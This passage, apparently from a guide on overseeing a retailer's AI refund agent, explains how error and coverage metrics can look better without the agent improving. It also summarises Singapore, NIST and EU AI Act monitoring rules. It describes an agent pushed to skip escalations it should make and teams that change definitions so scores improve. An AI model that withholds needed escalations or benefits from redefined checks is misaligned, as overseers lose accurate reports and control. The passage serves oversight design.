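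A team can lower an agent's error rate by giving it easier cases. Suppose the agent gets 1% of simple claims and 10% of disputed claims wrong, and a tenth of its claims are disputed. Its error rate is 1.9%. If the team sends all the disputed claims to staff, the rate falls to 1%, but the agent is no better than before. Sending hard cases to people is often sensible, but the team should not present the lower rate as an improvement in the agent or use it to ask for more authority. The retailer should report each kind of claim separately and calculate the overall rate using a fixed mix of simple and disputed claims. It can keep testing the agent on disputed claims by recording what the agent would have decided.

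A change in what counts as a violation is harder to spot. Suppose the agent skips a required check on 3% of payments, mostly by not asking for a photo. The team then stops requiring photos for claims under $20, and the rate falls to 1%. The new rule may be reasonable, since there is little reason to require a photo of a $5 mug. But someone outside the team should approve the change, and the retailer should score the same past cases under both definitions. If the rate under the old definition is still 3%, the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

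Teams can also raise coverage by discouraging escalation, for example by instructing the agent to ask staff "only when essential". Coverage might rise from 80% to 88%, and needless escalations would fall, but the case log wouldn't show when the agent should have asked and didn't. To counter this, teams can plant cases where the right choice is to ask, and give no credit for higher coverage if missed escalations rise. Reviewers need similar protection, because they will approve more proposals if managers rank them by speed or complain about rejections.

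Test scores can also improve misleadingly, without anyone trying to cheat, if engineers test a repair on the same cases that guided it. After fixing the errors that an audit finds, the refund agent's engineers should test the repair on cases from later months. Jackson and Khan, writing for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, say it is safer to upgrade the model than to edit the prompt to fix particular failures. Upgrading is safer for the validity of the test, but it carries other risks, as the trouble companies had with new models shows.

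### What official guidance and law require

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends releasing an agent gradually, logging what it does and continuing to test it for drift. It also advises companies to give priority to high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes, and to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, a serious one may require pausing the agent until a person has looked, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting it down and using a fallback.

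IMDA also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Auditors can test this by planting errors. The recommendations are not legally binding, and the January version of the framework gives no error rates or sample sizes for audits. Singapore released version 1.5 in May with feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

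In the United States, the NIST report describes problems but sets no requirements. It draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society. The scorecard above mostly covers the first area, so the retailer would need other checks for threats such as cyberattacks. Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards, performance baselines and thresholds for deciding when a change requires action, so a company can set its own limits without ignoring an established standard.

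The EU AI Act's main monitoring rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must keep automatic logs and allow effective human oversight, and their providers must monitor them after release. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III begin in December 2027, according to *How to Evaluate AI Systems*, a guide from Splunk, which sells monitoring software. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but if it serves customers in the EU, it has had to disclose since August 2026 that it is an AI.

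The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate for agents or say how many cases to audit. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, a legal commentary, contrasts the Act's binding duty to monitor with NIST's finding that validated methods don't yet exist. Companies with high-risk agents will have to choose their own measures and should be ready to explain them to a regulator.
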